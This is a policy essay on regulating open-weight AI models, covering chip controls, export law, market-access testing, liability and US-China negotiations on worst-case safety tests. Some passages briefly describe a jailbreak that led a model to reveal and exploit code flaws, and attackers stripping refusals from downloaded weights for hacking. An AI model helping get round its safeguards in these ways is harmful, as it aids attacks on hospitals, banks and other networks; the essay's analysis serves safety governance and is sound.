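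A location check does not help with a rented chip, because the chip is where its owner said it would be but the customer may be in another country. Identity checks at cloud companies address part of this problem. American officials have now gone further with a rule on data centres abroad. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that serves countries barred from buying them, according to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*. Because the rule applies to the customer's country, a criminal in a permitted country could still rent the chips.

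Old chips are also a problem for Gomes's plan. He accepts that chips without supervisory processors would keep working for years, and he compares the change to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-damaging chemicals while old equipment remained in use. The comparison works less well for an attack that needs only a few servers than for damage that adds up across all users, where every replaced machine reduces the total. Even if 95 per cent of the world's chips complied with the rules, a group that wanted to run one copy of Kimi K3 would still have plenty of non-compliant chips to choose from.

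Smuggling adds to the supply of unsupervised chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Infobae reports that Nvidia calls the diversion found by the authorities and the press "insignificant" compared with the computing power China already has. Investigators do not know how much smuggling they have missed, and Nvidia has a commercial reason to play the problem down.

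Soon after Kimi K3's launch, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand to train its models. The Information separately reported that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on restricted Blackwell chips from at least two Chinese cloud providers, because no single provider had enough. Asianet Newsable's article on both claims includes no response from Moonshot and does not mention Kratsios posting any evidence.

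In November, Bloomberg reported on documents filed with regulators in Beijing. According to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*, they showed that Moonshot had signed contracts in August to rent 32 servers with B300 chips. The contracts valued each server at roughly 350 per cent above the going American price. The article includes no response from Moonshot. These documents are stronger evidence than a social media post, but they date from after Kimi K3's release, so they cannot show how Moonshot trained it. It is unclear whether renting chips in Thailand broke the law. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes remote renting as a loophole that a pending bill would let the Commerce Department close. If the contracts are genuine, the controls made advanced chips much more expensive for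 Moonshot but did not stop it from getting access to them.

Chip controls can also encourage developers to publish weights, which makes their models more widely available. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* explained in 2025 that Chinese companies short of chips could release a model openly and let others run it on their own chips. Moonshot was still short of chips in 2026, when demand for Kimi K3 forced it to stop taking new subscribers within 48 hours.

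### How quickly hardware needs are falling

A hardware limit protects against a capability only while that capability needs a lot of hardware. Compression can reduce the requirement, though developers have already made much of the possible reduction. Storing parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory they need by three-quarters, but Kimi K3 already stores most of its parameters in 4 bits. Going down to 2 bits would shrink its weights to about 0.7 terabytes, small enough for one H200 server, but would probably make the model less capable. Distillation into a smaller model can save more memory because the smaller model has fewer parameters.

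Gomes cites two measurements of how quickly the cost of running models has fallen. According to Stanford's AI Index, running a system as good as GPT-3.5 became 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, found that prices for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. These figures are old, and they do not show that the memory requirement fell as quickly, because prices also fall when chips become faster or companies compete harder.

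According to Z.AI's figures, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on the ExploitBench hacking test within ten weeks in 2026, while needing about the same memory. It also beat the much larger Kimi K3. An attacker would have needed two H200 servers to run the best open-weight hacking model in July, but only three chips to run a better one in August.

Two comparisons on a single test are not enough to calculate an annual rate. It is possible, however, to work out what different rates would mean. GLM-5.3 needs about 375 gigabytes at 4 bits, and a good consumer graphics card has 24. The memory requirement would have to halve four times:

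375 ÷ 24 ≈ 16 = 2<sup>4</sup>

If each year researchers could halve the memory needed for a given level of hacking ability, a model as capable as GLM-5.3 would run on a home computer in about four years, or two if they could halve it every six months. Consumer graphics cards with more memory would shorten both periods. But the memory requirement might stop falling at some point, because a small model can store only a limited number of facts.

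### Privacy, surveillance and unequal access

Checking what a chip is doing is more intrusive than checking where it is, because it can reveal a company's trade secrets or a researcher's unpublished work. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, which puts the technology industry's case, says that a version of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification methods" and warns that this would add to allies' worries about the privacy and security of American technology. But a testing regime would gain most from verifying workloads, since a chip's location does not show whether somebody is running a dangerous model on it.

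Any power to restrict a chip remotely would be more dangerous still. A government could use it against political opponents or foreign competitors, and a hacker who took control of it could disable hospitals and banks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s device with a backdoor for the American government, which hardly anyone adopted. Supporters of the Chip Security Act respond that it may not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area, according to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. That protects users, but Gomes's third rule and Foster's operating licences would both need the power to restrict chips remotely.

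Gomes would require several parties to approve any restriction, as with the launch controls on some nuclear weapons. He also wants public records of each decision, independent audits, seats for civil society groups and rules that expire unless the authorities renew them. These are sensible protections against abuse by a single government. They would also slow the response to an emergency, and states that distrust one another would have to agree on whose approval is required.

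Hardware controls would give more power to countries that already have most of the hardware. Gomes reports that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. Only 30 countries have public cloud centres with suitable chips. Gomes proposes that regional authorities, under bodies such as the African Union, carry out checks and settle disputes. He also wants richer countries and development banks to help pay for the new chips. Without similar measures, the burden would fall mostly on countries with little say in the rules. Nvidia's new requirement already applies only to providers outside the United States.

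### Which models, and for how long

Hardware controls are not useful for models small enough to run on a phone or a single graphics card. Billions of suitable devices are already in use, and checking them would mean monitoring ordinary people's computers. If a small model fails a dangerous-capability test, the remaining options are to keep its weights private or to prepare for its misuse.

For a model like GLM-5.3, which fits on part of one server, controls on chips could make large operations harder to hide. A group running hundreds of copies would need hundreds of chips, and the cloud company renting them out could ask what they were for. A group running one copy would look like any other small customer. Controls would be more effective against anyone who retrained the whole model, because that takes a cluster and leaves a larger record. A testing agency could reasonably consider this when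 deciding what budget to assume for an adversary, but it should still assume that criminals can run the model and remove its refusals.

Hardware controls would work best for models of Kimi K3's size or larger, because most people who run them depend on a data centre. Governments could require data centres to host only versions that have passed a safety test. They could start with the large cloud companies and existing attestation tools, without waiting for FlexHEG. Such a rule would not stop a state or company with its own servers from running other versions, and each new generation of chips makes the largest current models easier to run privately. Kimi K3 already fits in a single server of the newest type.

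The protection would last longer against casual users than against organised groups. At the illustrative rates above, most home computers would be unable to run a model with GLM-5.3's hacking ability for two to four years, but a group with a few thousand dollars can rent enough hardware today. Chips with built-in supervision would take years to replace the old ones, and by then much smaller models may be able to do what Kimi K3 does now. A regulator could use hardware controls to gain some time after a very large model's release, but would have to set a date to stop relying on them and regularly test the best smaller models to see whether that date should come sooner.

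## Export controls and conditions on market access

A government can also apply trade law to the model itself. Export controls restrict what leaves a country, while conditions on market access restrict what companies may sell or use inside it. A state can impose either one without other states' agreement. Neither gives the United States much power over the decision to publish a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, because a Chinese company trained and released it. American export law mainly affects American models, and American market rules apply only once someone offers the Chinese model to customers in the United States.

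### Why export law exempts published weights

The Commerce Department requires licences to export certain goods, software and technology. With a few exceptions, its regulations do not apply to software and technology that the public can obtain and freely pass on. Weights posted for anyone to download and share therefore fall outside the regulations. Weights offered through a gated download would probably still be covered, because recipients are not allowed to pass them on.

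In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the first general export control on model weights. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, explains that it covered models whose training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes two large exemptions, one for all open-weight models and one for any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open-weight model. Each release of a stronger open-weight model would therefore have exempted more closed models, however dangerous they were.

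The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* in June 2026 that the administration was still not enforcing the Biden-era controls on models.

### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent a letter restricting foreign access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied partly on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the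 restriction also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

Officials acted because someone had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reported that the jailbreak made the model point out security flaws in code and, in one case, show how to exploit one. After Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, the department made an exception for certain trusted partners on 26 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safety filter that the department's AI laboratory had tested. National Law Review reported in July that Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions.

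Each of these steps worked because Anthropic controlled access. Officials could not have done the same with Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2, which came out within days of the order. Lawfare reports that Z.AI marketed it as offering access without borders.

The order worked in practice, but its legal basis is uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreign user sends a prompt and receives a reply. Sending someone a file of weights looks much more like an ordinary export, but the exemption for published technology applies once the file is public.

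### Where export controls can still work

Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after publication, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, meaning points that a developer or user cannot easily avoid. His general claim is sound, and there appear to be several such points between a model's training and its use.

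- **Weights before publication.** A developer's own government can require a licence while the weights are still private. The United States might try to stop an American upload with a letter like the one to Anthropic, though no court has ruled on such an order. Only China has comparable power over Moonshot. In July 2026 its commerce ministry was reportedly discussing limits on sending weights and training data abroad with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. Beijing has since proposed new export controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the proposal as a signal that China could stop the flow of open models, though it has not done so.
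- **Supplies for the next model.** A developer needs chips and data. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. A government could require licences for that work. It could also restrict what closed American models produce for foreign users, since Just Security, a law and security publication, points out that an adversary can benefit from a model's outputs without obtaining its weights.
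- **Services.** An American company that sends controlled technical drawings to a chatbot in China may be exporting them. It can usually avoid this by running the same model on its own computers in the United States.

These controls cannot recall a model once its weights are published. They mostly affect future releases, so a testing agency would need to get its results to the licensing authority, which for a Chinese model is in Beijing, before the developer publishes the weights.

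### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried to control the export of published code before. In the 1990s it required licences to export strong encryption software, and it treated posting the code on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued the government because he wanted to publish an encryption program.

In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that Bernstein's source code was speech. It found the licensing scheme unconstitutional because officials had too much discretion, no firm deadlines and too little supervision by the courts. The appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place. Another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange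 ideas. It added that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

*The Crypto Wars Are Back*, a blog post by the software security company Corgea, treats the June order as a sequel to this dispute and argues that such controls restrain only the people who least need restraining. The comparison fits the order poorly, because the order cut off every user for weeks. It is more relevant to a ban on publishing weights.

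The courts' reasoning would carry over only in part:

- A programmer can read source code and learn how it works, but nobody can read billions of weights in that way. Researchers do study weights and publish what they find, so the argument for treating them as speech is weaker but still has some force.
- Under *Junger*, the government would have to show that the harm is real and that its rule would directly reduce it. A worst-case test could supply evidence of the harm. The second requirement is harder to meet if people can download an equally capable model from abroad.
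- The objections to the licensing procedure in *Bernstein* carry over best. An agency that could block publication would be on safer ground with public criteria, a deadline and an appeal to a court. Anthropic said that the June letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

### Admitting models only after a test

A government that cannot stop a foreign release can still decide what companies may sell at home. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (August 2026) proposes that the United States allow any model onto its market, open or closed and foreign or domestic, once it has passed tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. Testing would continue afterwards, and a model could lose market access if a new flaw emerged. The article leaves open who would run the tests, and mentions both an industry body under federal supervision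 and a network of auditors under CAISI.

Such testing is feasible, since CAISI examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights. The article also argues that China could hardly object, because it screens AI models before companies offer them to the Chinese public. But China's rules apply to services and do not clearly cover uploading a model's weights. The American proposal has the same difficulty, because a closed model enters the market when its developer sells access, while an open-weight model may enter when a cloud company offers it, a business builds it into a product, or somebody downloads it at home.

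Regulators could enforce the condition fairly easily against cloud companies. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper citing Z.AI, reported that Amazon's cloud service began offering GLM-5.3 in October. A law could bar Amazon from offering the model until it passed safety testing. If Z.AI refused to take part, Amazon could submit the weights itself, which it could not do with a foreign closed model.

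A developer would lose money if its model failed safety testing and was excluded from the American market, but the amount would depend on the model's licence. Moonshot could lose fees from large hosting companies, whereas Z.AI would lose less because anyone may host GLM-5.2 without paying.

The larger weakness is that an attacker does not need market access. The House committees cite reports that someone broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, using a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their own computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), but that rule was meant to address data leaks, not criminal use of the model against banks. Testing before market access would protect customers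 from unsafe products and give developers a reason to take care, but it would do little to protect people from attackers who download the weights elsewhere.

### Who would be liable

Just Security's proposal does not settle who would pay if a model admitted to the market caused harm. Suppose someone in Ohio downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro, removes its refusals and uses it to break into a hospital's computer systems. The attacker would be liable, but the hospital may never identify the attacker, who may also have no money to pay damages.

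The hospital could try to sue Moonshot. It would first have to persuade an American court to take jurisdiction over a Beijing company whose only connection with the case may be a file on Hugging Face. It would then have to show that Moonshot was at fault for a version someone else had altered. Even if the hospital won, Moonshot might have no assets in the United States to collect. Moonshot could use the licence to limit its liability to users, but the hospital never agreed to it.

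dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* suggests giving each duty to whoever controls the relevant decision. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) similarly regards the firms that provide access to models as often the best placed to act. Applied to open-weight models, the principle would work roughly as follows:

| Who | What they control | Main obstacle to a claim |
|---|---|---|
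| Foreign developer, such as Moonshot | Training, safeguards and the decision to publish | Jurisdiction, and collecting the money |
| Company that fine-tunes a model and sells the result, such as Anysphere | Its changes and its customers | Proving which company's work caused the harm |
| Hosting service, such as Amazon's | Which models it offers, and how it monitors them | Showing that it ignored a reasonable precaution |
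| Business that uses a model, such as Airbnb | The task, the data and what the model may do | Fewer, since customers deal with it directly |
| Private user | How to use or alter the model | Finding the person |

This arrangement works for ordinary commercial harm because there is usually a solvent company within reach of the courts between the foreign developer and the customer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, takes a similar approach. It covers software and lets an injured person claim against the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU, but it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

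In the hospital example there is no importer or hosting service, because the attacker downloaded the file directly. Liability rules cannot fill that gap, but they could support a testing regime. A law might limit the liability of a hosting company that offers a tested version with its safeguards intact, and hold a company that offers an untested version fully responsible.

### What the DeepSeek exclusion covers

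The United States has already excluded one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, from part of its market. On 20 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published an order requiring civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The order had been in force since 24 July, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). It also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. Many federal contractors must check whether they have supplied or used any of these products and report what they find within three business days. The order does not restrict private businesses or individuals outside federal contracts.

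DHS based the order mainly on the security of government data. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the department objected to DeepSeek keeping servers in China and to the personal information the company collects when people open accounts. These are good reasons to keep officials from using DeepSeek's own app, but they do not apply to weights an agency runs on its own computers. DHS also said the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses, but the research it cited was about flaws in the iPhone app. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of the privacy concerns could apply equally to American models.

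The order is weak evidence about what a safety-based ban would achieve, because DHS did not base it on a test of dangerous capabilities and named only DeepSeek, although CAISI had just rated Z.AI's GLM-5.2 more highly. The order shows that an exclusion can cover derivatives as well as original models, at least where the government is the customer and can demand answers from its suppliers.

### Reliance and cost

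The House committees want to go further. In November they recommended banning all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They compare the models with equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, which small American carriers kept buying after official warnings because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace such equipment.

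The comparison is useful but incomplete. A company may well need months to replace a model built into many of its products, and as the committees point out, a renamed derivative is harder to trace than a radio mast. But a company that has downloaded the weights can keep using them if the supplier withdraws, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in a single evening. The company still depends on Chinese developers for the next version, which they could withhold or charge more for.

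American firms have practical reasons for using open-weight models. Uren reports that 60 per cent of American requests through OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Airbnb told the committees that these models gave it "full flexibility", compared with the "limited flexibility" of closed ones. According to Global Times, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.96 per million output tokens in about September, against $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. A business that generates 10 billion tokens a month would pay about $40,000 for V4 Pro and $200,000 for Opus 5.5, though the two models are not equally capable.

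Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the Business Software Alliance made this appeal in December. The group said that companies across industry sectors benefit from the models, partly through lower costs. Software companies have a financial interest in cheap models, but the committees themselves accept that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative that is competitive on price and performance. They propose a national initiative to build one with public computing power and federal purchases.

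Political pressure has had some effect without a ban. Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Anysphere can do this more easily than most firms because its new owner, SpaceX, develops its own models.

### The dispute over copying

American officials also want to restrict Chinese models because they believe the developers copied American models through distillation. In September the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Distillation can be legitimate, but the congressional committees investigating Chinese AI companies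 object when a company does it through fraudulent accounts or breaks the American developer's terms of service, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*.

Officials alleged that Moonshot had used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which Moonshot denies. This accusation is the best known but among the least convincing, because Moonshot had less than three weeks of access to Fable 5 before launching Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, went offline three days later and returned on 1 July, and Kimi K3 launched on 16 July. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert concluded that training on Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3. Moonshot could still have distilled earlier American models.

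The Just Security article argues that companies should take such complaints to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing products out of the country. This would separate a commercial dispute from national security, but it might not work for model weights, because a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission's power over imported "articles" does not cover data sent electronically.

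Copying matters for safety if it gives a developer dangerous capabilities without the original's safeguards, as the committees fear. A tester can check directly for dangerous capabilities and missing safeguards, and the result does not depend on how the developer obtained the capabilities. A simple way to separate the grounds for restricting a model is to ask whether each would apply to an identical model from an American company.

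| Objection | Would it apply to an identical American model? | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The model could help someone carry out a serious attack | Yes | The same capability test for all models |
| It may contain hidden flaws or manipulated answers | Yes, though a hostile government makes deliberate ones more likely | Inspection before sensitive uses |
| It sends data to China | No, and not to a Chinese model run locally either | Restrict the service, not the weights |
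| Its developer copied an American model | Only if the American company had done the same | A legal claim against the developer |
| American firms rely on a foreign supplier | No | Better domestic alternatives |

### Whether trade law would allow a test

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit how far a member may favour its own suppliers or discriminate between foreign ones, but allow exceptions for protecting human life and for essential security. The United States could defend a single test for all highly capable models more easily than a ban on Chinese models, provided that the test's threshold did not apply mainly to foreign products. The current American review, however, exempts open models, and therefore most Chinese ones.

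Trade law would probably not stop a determined government. The United States maintains that each country judges its own security interests, although a WTO panel rejected that view in a 2019 dispute between Russia and Ukraine. The WTO's appeals body has also had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing country can block a final ruling by appealing.

American law may be the greater obstacle to an emergency ban. Officials have considered using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict foreign transactions. But the act exempts trade in "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok. No court has decided whether the exemption covers model weights. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a law that creates the test.

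Firms' dependence on Chinese models makes a broad ban expensive, but governments could still require testing. Most of these firms use the models for routine work such as customer service and coding, and many could manage with one well below the frontier. If testing were required only above a fixed level of dangerous capability, firms could keep using cheaper models while an agency examined the few that might cause serious harm.

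## What an international agreement would need

If one country stops its developers from publishing a dangerous model, the protection lasts only until a developer elsewhere publishes an equally capable one. An agreement between several countries has the same weakness whenever a capable state stays out:

time gained by holding a model back = outsider's lag + any time the outsider waits before publishing

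### An outsider three months or three years behind

Suppose a developer in a member state finishes a model on 1 January 2027. It fails a worst-case test because a modified version can break into well-defended company networks, so the members keep the weights private. If a developer outside the agreement is three months behind and publishes whatever it builds, anyone can download an equally capable model on 1 April. The members could use those three months to fix the flaws their own model has found, but not to replace much old software. Their developer would also lose users to the outside developer and have a good argument for publishing its next model.

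If the outsider is three years behind, it will have an equal model in January 2030. By then the members would have had time for repairs that take much longer, and would probably have far stronger models for defense. But the outsider could shorten its lag by stealing the weights, distilling the model through an API, or building on an open-weight model that the members allowed because it was just below their threshold. The agreement itself may lengthen the lag, because outsiders have a weaker model to start from if members withhold their most capable weights.

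Which case is more realistic depends mainly on China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AISI that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Most of those open-weight models are Chinese, so an agreement without China would look much like the three-month case. If both China and the United States joined, few developers outside the agreement would be close to the frontier. Hedlin also cites one count in which American developers produced 59 significant models in 2025 and Chinese developers 35, while France and the United Kingdom produced one each.

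Having few capable developers makes an agreement easier to keep as well as to negotiate. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them independently has a 10 per cent chance of publishing a dangerous model in a given year. The chance that none does so is:

with 3 developers: 0.9<sup>3</sup> ≈ 73%

with 30 developers: 0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 4%

In practice, a developer that sees a competitor publish its model weights is more likely to do the same. The number of capable developers will also grow as training becomes cheaper, so it would be easier to start with a few states now and add others later.

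A similar dispute concerns whether democracies can risk slowing AI development itself. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that they can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. An agreement on publishing weights avoids some of this difficulty. A developer that keeps its weights private can still use the model, sell access to it and train its successor, so its country can keep its technical lead. However, the developer loses customers who want to run the model themselves, and its country loses some influence in countries that rely on open models.

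### What states have agreed so far

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no international consensus on open-weight models. At the Paris AI summit that February, 64 signatories had endorsed open-source AI for the public without addressing the most advanced models separately. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and Z.AI (then called Zhipu AI), promised to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, and no outside body could enforce the promise.

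The AI security institutes have gone furthest in testing models together. Ten members founded their international network in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In a first trial, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, factual accuracy and performance in several languages.

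A larger exercise led by Singapore tested two more open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages with over 6,000 translated prompts. The models' safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the AI systems that graded the answers sometimes gave different grades from human graders. A third exercise tested agents on tasks involving fraud, data leaks and cybersecurity, mainly to learn how to run such tests. These exercises showed that institutes in different countries can test the same model together and learn why their results differ. Because the exercises tested the models as released, they did not show whether the institutes could agree on a worst-case test.

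The United Nations has a broader membership but less technical capacity. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, has called for shared thresholds. The General Assembly limited the panel to non-military AI and to advice that does not prescribe policy, so states would have to negotiate the thresholds themselves.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

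On 24 September 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States, the two most important states for an agreement, had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). At a summit in Washington that week, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count. The channel might help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but nothing announced so far requires either government to give notice before a developer publishes weights.

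On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention testing, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. Exchanging practices would not commit either side to using the other's tests or accepting the results.

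Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when they would appear or how they would apply. Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement included that agreement. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI. None of these accounts mentions a common test or a rule for open-weight models.

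UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next session of the dialogue. By early December, neither appeared to have published an account of it. Gilad Abiri had suggested three days earlier, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the dialogue address what developers must do before they release a system, which would bear directly on open-weight models.

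Because the dialogue is part of the trade consultations, a trade dispute could interrupt it. The US tightened its chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened countermeasures. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the restrictions to strain relations further. Even so, experts in Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity. Kyle Chan of Brookings told EconoTimes that the two sides might start by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information. Test results for models that are already public would fit that description.

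### Checking published weights without trust

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China in June 2026 that open-weight models are an unusually promising subject for cooperation because either country can download a model and check whether it meets a standard. With a closed model, it would have to trust the developer or ask for access. They propose a technical working group that would meet regularly, compare concerns and practices, and perhaps develop shared standards for high-risk models.

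The US government's CAISI already tests Chinese models, and a think tank linked to the Chinese government has evaluated 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. A working group could have both countries run the same tests on GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then look for the cause of any difference in the scores. Neither country would have to reveal anything about its closed models.

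Loke and Casper warn that governments may be tempted to use safety standards against each other, for instance by writing them to target the weaknesses of the other country's models. Testing both countries' models would make such bias easier to see. A larger limit is that this checking can begin only after a model is published. The two sides could still compare their methods on past models. If the methods agree, each side would have more reason to trust the other's results on the next model before its release.

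### A common threshold and a common test

Members of an agreement would first have to decide what level of dangerous capability is unacceptable. Their current rules are very different. The United States uses a classified cyber benchmark, the EU uses training compute, and China mostly limits the content models may produce.

Open-weight models would give negotiators shared reference points. Every member could test the same files of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and gpt-oss-120b, and then discuss which, if any, should have stayed private. A rule that any model more capable than a particular published one needs review would be easier to agree on than an abstract description of danger.

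Making the threshold fair would be harder. American companies keep their strongest models closed while Chinese companies publish theirs, so a limit on publication would constrain China more. Hedlin argues that an American proposal could look like a pretext for damaging China's AI industry if the United States had no open models capable enough for the rules to cover. He wants the United States to build such models. This would make the two governments' commitments comparable, but it would also create more models that somebody might publish. It would be safer to agree on the threshold before those models are ready.

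For a common worst-case test, every member would need to assume the same adversary, with a stated budget, amount of time and supply of data. Members could share these figures fairly freely, but they would be less willing to share their best methods for making a model more dangerous, since rivals could use them.

Member institutes could keep their methods private and compare only their scores. A low score may only mean that the tester lacked skill, so members should rely on the highest score that any of them can demonstrate. An institute could do this by running its modified version of the model on harmless stand-in tasks while the others watch. Open weights let every institute practise on the same models and find out whose testers are strongest. Before a model's weights are published, though, an institute can modify the model only if the developer allows it.

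### Accepting each other's results

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test instead of repeating it. The United States and the EU do this for inspections of medicine factories. The American regulator assessed each EU country's inspectors before relying on their work. AI institutes could assess one another in a similar way, by testing models that are already public.

Members would also need to know that the file a developer publishes is the one the foreign institute tested. They could check this with a hash, which reveals nothing useful about the weights. The developer would give the other members the hash before release. Once the weights were public, anyone could compute the hash again and see whether it matched. A foreign institute cannot easily make the same check on a closed model.

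Mistakes would be more serious than with medicines, however, because a wrongly approved drug can be recalled but the weights of a published model cannot. Members would therefore need the right to challenge a test result before the weights are published. They could also begin by recognising each other's tests only for models well below the threshold, where an error would do less damage.

### Notice, refusal and breaches

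Other members need notice of a release if they are to challenge a result in time. A simple way to give notice could be to open a model to users before publishing its weights, as Moonshot did 11 days ahead for Kimi K3 and 12 days ahead for Kimi K3.1 Pro. An agreement could require developers to offer a model through an API for at least 30 days before they publish the weights, and to let the members' institutes fine-tune it there. Foreign governments could then run much of a worst-case test without holding the weights.

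The developer would show its competitors what it had built and alert foreign intelligence services to it. The rule would also be unworkable for the thousands of people who publish small changes to existing models, so it should apply only to developers able to train a model near the threshold or retrain one extensively.

If a model failed safety testing, its developer would have to keep the weights private, though it might still sell supervised access. Neither the American testing order nor China's rules for AI services clearly gives officials the power to enforce this, so both countries would probably need to pass new laws or rely on export controls.

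The agreement would also need to settle what happens if a member is withholding a model and a developer outside the agreement publishes an equally capable one. Continuing to withhold the member's model would then protect hardly anyone. But if the restriction ended automatically, the least careful outside developer would determine what members could publish. It would be better for the members to review each case, because the withheld model might still be cheaper to run or easier to modify than the published one.

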